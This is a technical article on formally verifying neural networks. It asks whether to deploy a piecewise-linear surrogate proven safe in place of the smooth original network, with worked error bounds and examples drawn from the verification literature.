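# Deploying the formally verified piecewise-linear surrogate instead of the smooth original network

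## What is a verified surrogate, and why might it differ from the network that runs?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that proves facts about programs mathematically. Its tools take a trained network and a requirement, and try to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in a given range, including the infinitely many that testing can't cover. The tools that give exact answers work best on networks made of straight-line pieces. Many networks contain smooth curves instead, so engineers sometimes build a second network, called a surrogate, that imitates the first using straight pieces, and prove the requirement on the surrogate. Someone must then decide which of the two networks goes into the product.

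### Networks, activation functions and properties

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers, in one direction and without loops. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, and then applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to each result separately. In symbols, layer $k$ computes

$$z_k = W_k\, a_{k-1} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \sigma(z_k)$$

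where $a_0$ is the input, training supplies the weights $W_k$ and constants $b_k$, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. (The last layer usually leaves $\sigma$ out.) Without activation functions the whole network would collapse into a single multiply-and-add, and verifying it would be easy. The difficulty comes entirely from $\sigma$.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most important activation function for verification. It computes $\max(0, z)$, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. The sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU have no straight segments. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the related tanh are S-shaped curves. GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and SiLU multiplies $z$ by its sigmoid.

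Nobody can write down a mathematical definition of recognising a cat correctly, so verifiers check narrower properties. As Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, sets them out, such a property has a precondition, which picks out a region of inputs, and a postcondition, which every output from that region must satisfy. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used one of the plainest:

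$$\text{for every } x \in I:\quad f(x) \in [l, h]$$

Their network took the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. The property was that no combination of angles in the allowed region $I$ produces a prediction outside a safe interval. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition, and verification amounts to an exhaustive search for one. If the search covers the whole region and finds none, the property holds.

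### Why straight pieces allow exact answers

A small example shows how a search over infinitely many inputs can finish. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 2, two ReLU nodes $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-1)$, and the output $y = h_1 - 2h_2$. Each node is either off (its output is zero) or on (it passes its input through), which gives four combinations:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | where it applies | output | largest output |
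| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | $x \le 0$ | $0$ | 0 |
| on | off | $0 \le x \le 1$ | $x$ | 1 |
| on | on | $x \ge 1$ | $2 - x$ | 1 |
| off | on | nowhere | – | – |

Within each row the network is a linear function, so finding its largest value is routine. The largest output over the whole region is therefore exactly 1. The property "$y$ never exceeds 1.2" holds with a margin of 0.2, the distance between the largest output and the limit. The property "$y$ never exceeds 0.9" fails. One counterexample from the second row is $x = 0.95$, which anyone can check by running the network.

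The same reasoning applies to networks of any size. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, calls the on and off states phases. Once a solver has fixed the phase of every node, it can check whether a counterexample exists by solving a linear program, a system of linear inequalities for which fast methods exist. A network with $n$ ReLU nodes has at most $2^n$ phase combinations, so a solver that works through all of them must eventually reach an answer.

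It is also enormous, and the solvers differ mainly in how they avoid visiting most of it. SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories) pair a search engine for true-or-false choices with a second engine that handles the linear arithmetic. Mixed-integer solvers give each node a variable that must be 0 or 1 and stands for its phase. Branch-and-bound tools first compute a cheap outer estimate of what the network can output, and split the problem into cases only where the estimate is too loose to settle the matter. For a ReLU node whose input $c$ lies between a negative bound $l$ and a positive bound $u$, Ehlers's version of that estimate confines the output $d$ to a triangle:

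$$d \ge 0, \qquad d \ge c, \qquad d \le \frac{u\,(c - l)}{u - l}$$

If no counterexample exists even with this extra freedom, none exists in the real network, so the solver can discard all the phase combinations underneath at once.

These shortcuts determine whether exact verification is practical. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to postpone splitting a ReLU node into its two cases until necessary. The resulting tool was tested on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLU nodes, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and solved them all. Within the four-hour limit, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three, two general SMT solvers solved two each, and two others solved none. In harder experiments, the deepest reported nesting of case splits was 69, far below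 the 300 ReLU nodes. Some of those queries still ran out of time, which is unsurprising because the paper also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Given enough time, a complete verification procedure either proves the property for every input in the region or returns a counterexample. In practice, tools compete on what they can verify within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report on a yearly contest that compares the tools for scale and speed on common file formats and hardware.

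### What a smooth curve takes away

If tanh replaces ReLU, the table of cases no longer exists, because tanh is curved on every interval. However finely a solver divides the input region, no finite list of linear programs describes the network exactly.

Nobody knows whether there is an exact method that does not rely on straight pieces. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that deciding properties of networks with sigmoid or tanh is equivalent to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed and that has been open since the 1950s. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can settle every statement about real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Such an algorithm exists for addition and multiplication alone. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that always terminates with a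 correct answer on smooth networks. Their theorem does not mention GELU, but GELU has no straight pieces to enumerate either.

A tool can handle a smooth curve by enclosing it. Albarghouthi shows the simplest way to do this for the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid always rises, inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs between 0.5 and about 0.73, so the enclosure allows any output in that range for those inputs, and does the same for other intervals. The enclosure contains every point on the curve, along with points that are not on it. A property proved for everything the enclosure allows therefore holds for the network too, but a counterexample may not apply to the network, because it may use an output that the curve never produces. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) encloses each activation between straight lines instead of boxes, which is tighter,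 and likewise describes the resulting method as sound but incomplete.

The theoretical loss is narrower than it first looks. *Verisig* (2018), a method for sigmoid networks that control physical systems, includes a proof that the question is decidable for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions, and notes that it becomes decidable for deeper networks if every constraint is relaxed by a small amount $\delta$. Isac and colleagues cite a similar result that, with a fixed error tolerance, computing the range of a network's output is NP-complete for both smooth and piecewise-linear activations. Enclosures also tighten as the slices get thinner, and *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives conditions under which the error shrinks in proportion to the widest slice. Enough refinement should therefore settle the question if a smooth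 network's worst output lies clearly on one side of the limit. The process might never end only if the worst output touches the limit exactly. In practice, the usual obstacle is that enough refinement may require far more slices than a solver can handle.

### Two networks, one program

The smooth original, $f$, is the trained network with its tanh, sigmoid, GELU or SiLU activations. The surrogate, $g$, is a piecewise-linear approximation of $f$, so complete verification applies to it. Both are mathematical functions over the real numbers, while the running program is compiled code that computes $f$ or $g$ on hardware with finite-precision numbers.

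Two gaps separate a proof about $g$ from the behaviour of a product. The transfer gap is the possibility that a property true of $g$ is false of $f$. Suppose the output must not exceed 0.35, the verifier proves that $g$ never exceeds 0.34, and $f$ differs from $g$ by up to 0.02 in places. Then the proof does not rule out $f$ reaching 0.36. The implementation gap is the possibility that a property true of a network over the real numbers is false of the running program, because each step of the program may round. This gap exists whether the program computes $f$ or $g$.

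Anyone who wants a guarantee for a smooth network has roughly three courses:

- Prove on $g$ and run $f$. The product keeps the network that training produced, and the proof has to carry across the transfer gap.
- Prove on $g$ and run $g$. The transfer gap no longer stands between the proof and the product, but the product now contains a different network from the one that training produced.
- Prove on $f$ directly and run $f$. There is no surrogate and no transfer gap, and the verifier has to work with enclosures of the smooth curves.

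A network that used ReLU from the start needs no surrogate, because it is already piecewise linear and can be verified directly. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified used ReLU.

Proving a property of $g$ and then running $f$ is acceptable if someone has measured the gap between them. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces each smooth activation with a piecewise-linear function plus a bounded error, and includes both in the mixed-integer solver's problem. The resulting output range is valid for $f$, though wider than the range of $g$ alone. Omitting the error term is unsafe because it treats $g$ as identical to $f$ when it is only a close approximation.

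### The first stand-ins were not meant to run

Pulina and Tacchella, who believed theirs was the first formal verification of a machine-learned function of this kind, verified a stand-in for the network they ran. Their networks had a single hidden layer of sigmoid nodes. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most $p/4$ over any input interval of width $p$. They covered the curve with boxes $p$ wide and $p/4$ tall, then used a solver called HySAT to check whether a network whose sigmoid nodes could output any value inside the boxes might leave the safe interval.

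If HySAT ruled this out, the original network was safe too. If it found a violation, their tool ran the original network on the midpoint of the violating region. If the original also violated the property, the counterexample was real and the search ended. Otherwise the counterexample was spurious, caused by boxes that were too coarse, and the tool made $p$ smaller and tried again.

Their robot-arm network had three hidden nodes. Its 141 training examples all lay within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, yet the tool found real inputs for which the prediction went beyond 0.55 metres. The tightest range it could prove was 0.575 metres either side, about 64% wider than intended. Even at this scale, greater precision took much longer. On an easier query, with a range of 0.65 metres, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with $p = 0.5$, about 30 seconds with $p = 0.05$, and some 27 hours with $p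 = 0.005$. Katz and colleagues, counting a follow-up paper of 2012, say the approach handled networks of up to 20 hidden nodes. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, a 2016 blog post, makes a fair objection to the property itself, which is that a line of code after the network can clamp the output if all one needs is to keep it within fixed bounds.

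The surrogate influenced the network in use only indirectly. Pulina and Tacchella added its spurious counterexamples to the training data, labelled with the original network's answers, and retrained. The range they could prove then shrank to 0.45 metres either side. The proof was still about a sigmoid network, which was also the network intended for use.

Katz and colleagues describe the box-based surrogate as a piecewise-linear approximation, which is a little loose, because a box assigns an interval of outputs to each input. A robot controller needs a single number, so this surrogate could not run in place of the network. A surrogate built from line segments does give a single number, once its error term is set aside. Schwartz and colleagues prove that any piecewise-linear function of one variable is a weighted sum of ReLU units, so such a surrogate is an ordinary ReLU network that an engineer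 could export and compile like any other. They use this result to connect their surrogates to existing verifiers, and the bounds they compute still apply to the smooth original.

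## What does running the surrogate settle, and what does it leave open?

The argument for putting $g$ in the product fits in three lines:

1. The verifier has proved the property of $g$.
2. $g$ is what runs.
3. So the property holds of what runs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it has no approximation error because the argument doesn't involve $f$. Any problem must come from a premise that is less accurate than it looks, or from readers who think line 3 covers more than it does.

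### One curve worked through

Take the smallest possible case, where $f$ is tanh itself. Build $g$ by joining the points of the tanh curve at 0, 1 and 2 with straight lines, and let the last line carry on past 2. For inputs from 0 upwards, this is a network with two ReLU nodes:

$$g(x) = 0.7616\,\max(0, x) - 0.5592\,\max(0, x - 1)$$

The property is that the output is at most 0.87 for every input from 0 to 1.5. Verifying it on $g$ takes two cases. Between 0 and 1, the second node is off, and $g$ rises in a straight line to 0.762. Between 1 and 1.5, both nodes are on, and $g$ rises more slowly to its maximum in the region, about 0.863. The property therefore holds with a margin of about 0.007.

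The same property is false of $f$, because tanh of 1.5 is about 0.905. In fact tanh passes 0.87 at an input of about 1.33 and violates the property on the whole top ninth of the region. It bends downwards for positive inputs, so a straight line between two of its points runs underneath it, and $g$ underestimates $f$ everywhere between the knots. (For a lower limit this would have been harmless. If $g$ never drops below some value between 0 and 2, neither does $f$.)

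| input | $f$ (tanh) | $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.501 | 0.419 |
| 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 1.50 | 0.905 | 0.863 |
| 1.60 | 0.922 | 0.883 |
| 3.00 | 0.995 | 1.166 |

The proof is about the surrogate $g$, so it applies directly to a product that runs $g$. If the product runs the original network $f$ instead, the proof is still correct, but applying it to the product requires working out how far apart $f$ and $g$ are.

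Deploying the surrogate also makes counterexamples more useful. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) verified much smaller stand-ins for 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to draw conclusions about the originals. Nine of the stand-ins were reported unsafe, but this didn't establish whether the corresponding originals were unsafe, so those still had to be verified directly. If the small networks had been the ones intended for deployment, a genuine counterexample to one of them would have been a defect in the product that developers could fix.

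### How true are the premises?

The first premise depends on exactly what the verifier read. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that verifiers work on a translation of the network into ONNX, a common file format. Engineers do much of that translation by hand, and nobody verifies it. The verifier is also a large program with bugs, though some verifiers can now output a proof for a simpler program to check. These ordinary engineering risks apply equally to a network that used ReLU from the start.

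The second premise is true only of $g$ as a function over the real numbers. The formula above has exact coefficients and exact addition, while the running program rounds the coefficients and the sums. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) treat the deployed network as a different mathematical object from the one on paper, because its output also depends on the hardware, the number format and the order of the operations. They call a verifier theoretically sound if whatever it proves is true of the network over the real numbers, and practically sound if whatever it proves is true of the running program in its deployment environment. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

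So the implementation gap remains. Line 2 should read "a program that approximates $g$ is what runs", and line 3 then needs a further premise about how good that approximation is. For the two-node example, rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic changes the output by less than a millionth, well within the margin of 0.007. In a deep network, or one that somebody has tampered with, the rounding error may exceed the margin.

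The second premise can hold almost literally in a related proposal, Jia and Rinard's *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). It also changes the deployed network so that the proof applies to it, but it changes the input instead of the activations. An added first layer rounds each measurement to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The rest of the network can therefore receive only finitely many inputs, 860,672 in the paper's collision-avoidance experiment, and verification means running it on all of them. That took less than a second, and the extra layer slowed the network by about 2%. If the enumeration uses the same implementation as the product, floating-point error can't invalidate the result, because the check has already produced the outputs that the product will give. The paper's own enumeration, however, ran in PyTorch on a workstation. The method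 works only with a small number of input variables, since the grid grows exponentially with that number. A piecewise-linear surrogate has no such limit, but its proof covers a continuum of inputs and so has to rely on mathematics about real numbers.

### What the conclusion does not cover

Even if both premises hold, the property may still be the wrong one, and running the surrogate instead of the original network doesn't change that. Albarghouthi, like some others, thinks specification is harder than verification.

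In collision avoidance, proving a property of the network does not establish that the whole system is safe. One standard ACAS Xu property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. That constrains a single execution of the network, but in flight the aircraft responds, the geometry changes, and the network runs again a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They usually found near-collisions within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. They analysed the real ReLU networks, so a transfer gap could not explain these failures.

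Cordeiro and colleagues give a scheme that shows what a stronger argument would need. Write $e$ for the code that turns physical quantities into the network's inputs, $u$ for the code that turns its outputs into a decision, and $s$ for the surrounding program. A proof about the whole program then has three parts:

$$\Xi(g)$$

$$\text{for every network } N:\quad \Xi(N) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ N \circ e)$$

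$$\text{for every } h:\quad \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$$

Here $\Xi$ is the property of the network alone, $\Phi$ is the matching property in terms of the actual problem, and $\Psi$ is what the whole program must do. The verifier proves only the first part. The other two hold for any network that has the property, so a team that has already proved them for $f$ can swap in $g* and reuse those proofs. If the team relied on simulations of $f$ to justify the wider system, it has to run them again with $g$.

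The proof also applies only within its region. In the tanh example, $g$ satisfies the limit for inputs up to 1.5 but exceeds it at 1.54. For larger inputs, $g$ rises above 1, which tanh never reaches, so downstream code that relies on outputs between −1 and 1 could fail on an input of 3. Bak and Tran met the same problem at full scale. They proved the loop safe, with its state rounded to a grid, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They then found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, although the system was supposed to work from 100 feet per second upwards. An engineer who runs $g$ therefore needs to know how often real inputs leave the proved region, and what happens when they do.

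Behaviour that people found by testing $f$ may not hold for $g$. Suppose tests had shown that $f$ gives at least 0.45 for an input of 0.55, and that another component depends on this. $f$ gives 0.501 there, but $g$ gives 0.419, so the swap removes a behaviour that nobody had proved or written down as a requirement. A high overall similarity score is weak protection against this. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely reproduced a regression network's outputs but lost its predictive advantage over simpler models. Several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Those surrogates were built to explain a network, and one with many line segments should follow $f$ far more closely, but the accuracy of $g$ on the real task still needs to be measured.

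### Properties about the task and properties about $f$

Whether running $g$ is enough depends heavily on how the requirement refers to $f$, if it refers to it at all.

"Never command a turn towards the intruder" is a property about the task. It is stated in terms of the intruder and the command, so one can check it on any network without knowing where the network came from. When $g$ is the deployed network, a proof on $g$ is enough to establish a property like this.

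"The output stays within 0.05 of the original network's" is a fidelity property. In the tanh example, $g$ meets the limit of 0.87 but fails this property, because the two curves are about 0.08 apart at an input of 0.5. Running $g$ does not help prove a fidelity property, which still requires a bound on the difference between the two networks, just as it would if $f$ were running.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define the two usual versions. Two networks are $\varepsilon$-equivalent on a set of inputs $X$ if

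$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

and Top-1 equivalent if both always choose the same class. For a pair of ReLU networks, proving either is coNP-complete, which puts it in the same difficulty class as proving an ordinary property of one network. With a smooth $f$ the position is worse. The question now involves both networks, so the curves that $g$ was meant to eliminate are back in the problem, and the verifier has to enclose them again. Nor can a cleverer $g$ avoid the issue by matching $f$ exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates that must equal the original at every input, which straight pieces cannot do for a curve like tanh.

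Bounding each network separately and subtracting gives a range far too wide to be useful, as *SimCert* (2026) illustrates for compressed networks. Differential verification instead bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer, which works well when their weights are similar. Teuber and colleagues report large speed-ups from it for $\varepsilon$-equivalence, but they found no benefit for Top-1 equivalence and argue that this is a general limit of the approach. The standard file format for properties is also inconvenient because it can refer to only one network at a time, as Cordeiro and colleagues mention.

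Some researchers want guarantees about both the surrogate and its closeness to the original network. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) replaces a network's activation functions with polynomials so that it can run on encrypted data. The construction already guarantees robustness for the deployed polynomial network, but the paper also bounds how far that network deviates from the original, and extends the tool by Teuber and colleagues to handle pairs of networks with different activation functions.

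A requirement that looks like a task property can also be partly about fidelity to $f$. For example, the requirement "every image close to this one must get the same steering angle" is partly about $f$ if the reference angle is the one $f$ gave for the original image. It depends on $f$ only at that one point, and running $f$ once supplies the angle. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead took the angle from the labelled test data, so that its properties would not depend on any particular network.

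Work by Shriver and colleagues is a close precedent for running the surrogate. They started from networks that were too large for the verifiers or used unsupported layers, and trained simpler networks to imitate them. One verifier ran for about 20,000 seconds per property on a 13-layer steering network without reaching a result, but finished in about 5,000 seconds on an 8-layer imitation. The developer was then to deploy the imitation if it met its critical properties and its error was acceptable. Shriver and colleagues state that the process does not guarantee that the two networks compute the same function, but that guarantee isn't needed when the properties are about the road.

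### Is there any point in keeping $f$?

An obvious objection is that deploying $g$ makes $f$ redundant. If $g$ is the network that runs, the proof is about $g$, and the requirements are about the task, then $f$ is an expensive network that is never deployed.

It may still have been the best way to get $g$. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted controllers in the form of decision trees, which are easy to verify but hard to train. They trained a neural network first and used it as a teacher. The tree controls the system, the network labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and a new tree learns from the accumulated examples, with more weight on situations where a wrong action is costly. On three small control problems the trees performed as well as the network. For a toy version of the game Pong, they set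 out to prove that the tree never loses, which is a property about the task, and the network plays no part in it. The verifier first found a case where the tree did lose, and they fixed it by making the paddle slightly longer. (*MoËT* (2019), a later paper on verifiable trees, distinguishes this kind of replacement from a shield, where the verified policy guards a network that keeps running.)

$f$ can also supply the weights for $g$. If an engineer keeps every weight and constant of $f$ and replaces only the activation functions with line segments, $g$ needs no training. $f$ is also useful as a reference for testing $g$, because it gives an expected answer for any input, including the many unlabeled ones. If the two networks disagree widely on an input, that input is worth examining, though the disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong.

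These replies explain why a team that already has $f$ would keep it, but they are less convincing as a reason to train $f$ in the first place. Bastani and colleagues needed a teacher because the existing method for training trees failed even on a simple balancing task, whereas ordinary training methods routinely produce ReLU networks. Anyone who proposes to train a smooth network only to replace it has to show that doing so gives a better $g$ than training a ReLU network on the same data.

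## How is a surrogate built, and how far can it stray from the original?

There are three ways to derive a piecewise-linear network $g$ from a trained smooth network $f$: replace the activation functions with piecewise-linear ones, replace them and then train further, or train a separate ReLU network to copy $f$'s outputs. A proof about $g$ is equally valid in each case. The choice affects how much of $f$ remains in $g$, whether anyone can bound the difference between the two, and how long the proof takes.

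### Editing, retraining and imitating

The most direct way to build a surrogate is to replace each smooth activation function in $f$ and keep everything else, including the weights, unchanged. The engineer picks a few input values on each smooth curve, called knots, and joins the curve's heights at those values with straight lines. Reggiani, Andri and Cavigelli (2023), in *Flex-SFU*, used this construction for speed rather than verification. They designed a hardware unit that computes activation functions this way and evaluated it on more than 700 vision and language models without retraining any of them.

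Alternatively, the edited network can be trained further. Its layers stay the same, but its weights move away from those of $f$ to suit the segments. This should allow fewer segments for a given accuracy, because the weights can compensate for a coarse curve. Training on $f$'s outputs keeps $g$ closer to $f$ than training on the original labels, which optimizes for the task and may move $g$ away from $f$ wherever $f$ was wrong. There is little published evidence on this approach. *Physics Informed Piecewise Linear Neural Networks for Process Optimization* (Koksal and Aydin, 2023) cites the closest evidence, earlier work from the same group that used 3-, 5- and 7-segment versions of tanh during training and reached similar performance.

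Imitation, the method Shriver and colleagues used, trains a new network to reproduce $f$'s outputs. They chose the simpler architecture by dropping or shrinking layers of the original, and training it took about 11 hours on average. The new network can be any size, and they suggest finding a size by binary search. Their original steering network had 82,669 neurons. An imitation with 161 neurons needed only about 30 seconds per property, but its mean squared error relative to the original was 0.062. The 8-layer imitation mentioned earlier had 74,045 neurons and an error of 0.008. Their originals already used ReLU, so they used imitation to reduce size, but the method would work the same way with a smooth $f$ because the new network learns only from $f$'s outputs.

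### A bent line is a sum of ReLUs

Standard verifiers can read an edited network because, as mentioned earlier, any piecewise-linear curve is a sum of ReLUs. Suppose the curve has kinks at $t_1 < \dots < t_k$, with slope $m_0$ to the left of the first kink and slope $m_j$ just after the $j$-th. Then

$$\hat\sigma(z) = \hat\sigma(t_1) + m_0\,(z - t_1) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} (m_j - m_{j-1})\,\max(0,\, z - t_j)$$

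Every ReLU is off to the left of $t_1$, which leaves a line of slope $m_0$. As $z$ passes each kink, one more ReLU switches on and changes the slope by the required amount, so the formula is exact.

Koksal and Aydin's three-segment tanh, which has kinks at −1 and 1, becomes

$$\hat\sigma(z) = 0.08z - 0.68 + 0.68\max(0, z+1) - 0.68\max(0, z-1)$$

Between the kinks this reduces to $0.76z$, and above 1 it is $0.08z + 0.68$, as they define it.

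To turn a whole layer into ReLUs, the engineer copies each neuron once per kink, subtracts $t_j$ from the constant of the $j$-th copy, and multiplies the copy's outgoing weights by the change in slope. A plain ReLU layer can't pass a value through unchanged, so Schwartz and colleagues handle the linear term with two ReLUs at the first kink, one active above it and one below. This means $k$ kinks take $k+1$ ReLUs, so a layer of 100 neurons with eight segments (seven kinks) each becomes a layer of 800.

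The product can compute the curve without summing ReLUs. The unit that Reggiani and colleagues designed stores a slope and an intercept for each segment, finds the segment that contains the input by a series of comparisons, and then does one multiplication and one addition. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same function as the sum of ReLUs, but rounding can make their results differ.

### How far one segment misses the curve

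Take a segment of width $h$ that meets a smooth curve $\sigma$ at both ends, and let $e(z)$ be the gap between the curve and the line. The gap is zero at the ends, so if it isn't zero throughout, its size peaks at some point $z^*$ in between, where its slope is zero. The nearer end, $c$, is at most $h/2$ away. By Taylor's theorem, for some $\xi$ between $z^*$ and $c$,

$$0 = e(c) = e(z^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e''(\xi)\,(c - z^*)^2$$

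A straight line has no second derivative, so $e'' = \sigma''$, and therefore

$$|e(z^*)| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \left(\tfrac h2\right)^2 \max|\sigma''| \;=\; \frac{h^2 \max|\sigma''|}{8}$$

For tanh the second derivative is $-2\tanh z\,(1-\tanh^2 z)$. Its largest size is $4/(3\sqrt3)$, about 0.770, at inputs of about ±0.66. The same calculation for the other common curves gives:

| activation | largest $\lvert\sigma''\rvert$ | error bound | at $h = 0.25$ |
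| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tanh | 0.770 | $0.096\,h^2$ | 0.0060 |
| sigmoid | 0.096 | $0.012\,h^2$ | 0.0008 |
| GELU | 0.798 | $0.100\,h^2$ | 0.0062 |
| SiLU | 0.500 | $0.063\,h^2$ | 0.0039 |

The bound is fairly tight for a single segment. In the earlier tanh example, with $h = 1$, the bound is 0.096 and the actual gap was about 0.08. The bound also predicts that doubling the number of knots should divide the largest error by 4 and the mean squared error by 16. Reggiani and colleagues measured average reductions by factors of 3.8 and 15.9 per doubling.

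With segments of equal width, covering tanh from −4 to 4 at $h = 0.25$ takes 32 segments, many of them where the curve is almost straight. Spacing the knots so that every segment has about the same error takes roughly half as many. *Model reduction, machine learning based global optimisation* (2024) describes a simple method for tanh that adds one knot at a time where it reduces the error most, and mirrors the result for negative inputs. Reggiani and colleagues start from even spacing, move the knots by gradient descent, and then repeatedly delete the least useful knot and insert one in the worst segment. For GELU with five knots between −2 and 2, uneven spacing reduced the mean squared error by a factor of seven.

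A low mean squared error suits an accelerator, but it can hide a large error over a narrow range of inputs. Schwartz and colleagues instead minimise the largest error, using a dynamic program that searches over possible knot positions. They measure this error at 1,000 grid points per curve, so the true maximum could be larger. They derive a correction for the error between points, but leave it out of their experiments because it looked negligible in the cases they checked. A team that relies on such a bound to run $f$ should include the correction, but the proof doesn't depend on it if the team runs $g$.

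### Errors grow from layer to layer

The second layer of $g$ receives inputs that are already slightly wrong, and then adds an error of its own. Let $z$ be the weighted sum that reaches a neuron in $f$, and $\hat z$ the one that reaches its counterpart in $g$. Then

$$|\sigma(z) - \hat\sigma(\hat z)| \;\le\; |\sigma(z) - \sigma(\hat z)| + |\sigma(\hat z) - \hat\sigma(\hat z)| \;\le\; \Lambda\,|z - \hat z| + \varepsilon$$

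where $\Lambda$ is the steepest slope of $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the segments. The two sums differ by at most the old error times $N$, the layer's weight norm, which here means the largest total of absolute weights feeding any one neuron. For tanh, $\Lambda = 1$, which leaves

$$\text{new error} \;\le\; N \times \text{old error} + \varepsilon$$

With $N = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.006$, the bound is 0.006 after one layer, 0.024 after two and 0.078 after three. An output layer without an activation function multiplies the last bound by its weight norm and adds no approximation error.

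The error's growth depends on whether $\Lambda N$ is above or below 1. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the same weights multiply the error by at most 0.75 per layer, and the total is at most $4\varepsilon$ at any depth. For tanh, ten layers give a bound of about 177. This bound is uninformative if $g$, like tanh, keeps its activations between −1 and 1, because two such values can't be more than 2 apart.

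Schwartz and colleagues prove a version of this recursion neuron by neuron and attribute most of the slack in the bound to two simplifications. First, the bound uses the steepest slope everywhere, although a tanh neuron with an input near 2 passes on only about 7% of a small incoming error. Second, it ignores cancellation. If a neuron has weights of 1.5 and −1.5 and both inputs are 0.006 too low, the errors cancel exactly, but the bound still includes an error of 0.018. The bound also assumes that every neuron is at the worst point of its segment at the same time.

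They use the bound mainly to rank neurons. A neuron should get more segments if its error can be greatly amplified on the way to the output, and dividing a fixed total of segments on this basis is a version of the knapsack problem. They tested this on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate shape for each activation curve. On a weather-forecasting network with about 22,000 parameters and an average of five segments per curve, the width of the provable output range fell from 0.715 with equal allocation to 0.511 with the ranked allocation. On a network for a prosthetic leg, the width rose slightly, from 0.748 to 0.792. These ranges are valid for $f$, so they include the approximation error. Widening the weather network's input region tenfold increased the width only from 0.511 to 0.691, which suggests that most of the width at the smaller region comes from the approximation error.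 The range doesn't need to include that error if $g$ is deployed instead of $f$.

This analysis assumes that $f$ and $g$ share their weights. If retraining changes the weights, each neuron's error bound needs an additional term for that change. For example, if a neuron has 100 incoming weights, each changes by 0.01, and the activations are at most 1, its weighted sum can shift by as much as 1.0, far more than a segment error of 0.006. The retrained network may well behave more like $f$ than the unretrained one does, but this kind of bound can't be used to show that. If an imitation has different layers from $f$, the two can't be compared layer by layer. It is always possible to run both networks on many inputs, but the largest difference found that way is only a lower bound on the largest true difference.

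### More segments, longer proofs

Halving $h$ divides the segment error by four and doubles the number of segments in every neuron. The number of combinations of segments across neurons grows much faster. For a hundred neurons, going from two segments each to eight shrinks the error bound by a factor of 16 but raises the number of combinations from $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, to $8^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

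In *Extending Neural Network Verification*, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) describe an exact method that tracks the set of values that can reach each layer and, at each neuron, splits that set into one part per segment. The method handles hard tanh, a ready-made three-segment activation that clamps its input to between −1 and 1 and differs from the real tanh by up to 0.24. Because of this splitting, the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a similar reason why verifiers for smooth networks usually enclose each curve between two straight lines. Several segments would fit better, but the constraints would multiply from layer to layer.

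The raw count overstates the work, however. If a neuron's input varies by only 0.2 over the whole region, it can touch at most two segments of width 0.25, however many the full curve has, so properties about small regions take comparatively little computation to verify. The count for the sum of ReLUs is also too high. Seven ReLUs have 128 on-off combinations, but only eight can occur when they represent the kinks of one curve, because a ReLU further along can't be on while an earlier one is off. A general-purpose verifier may still check the impossible combinations unless someone adds this constraint.

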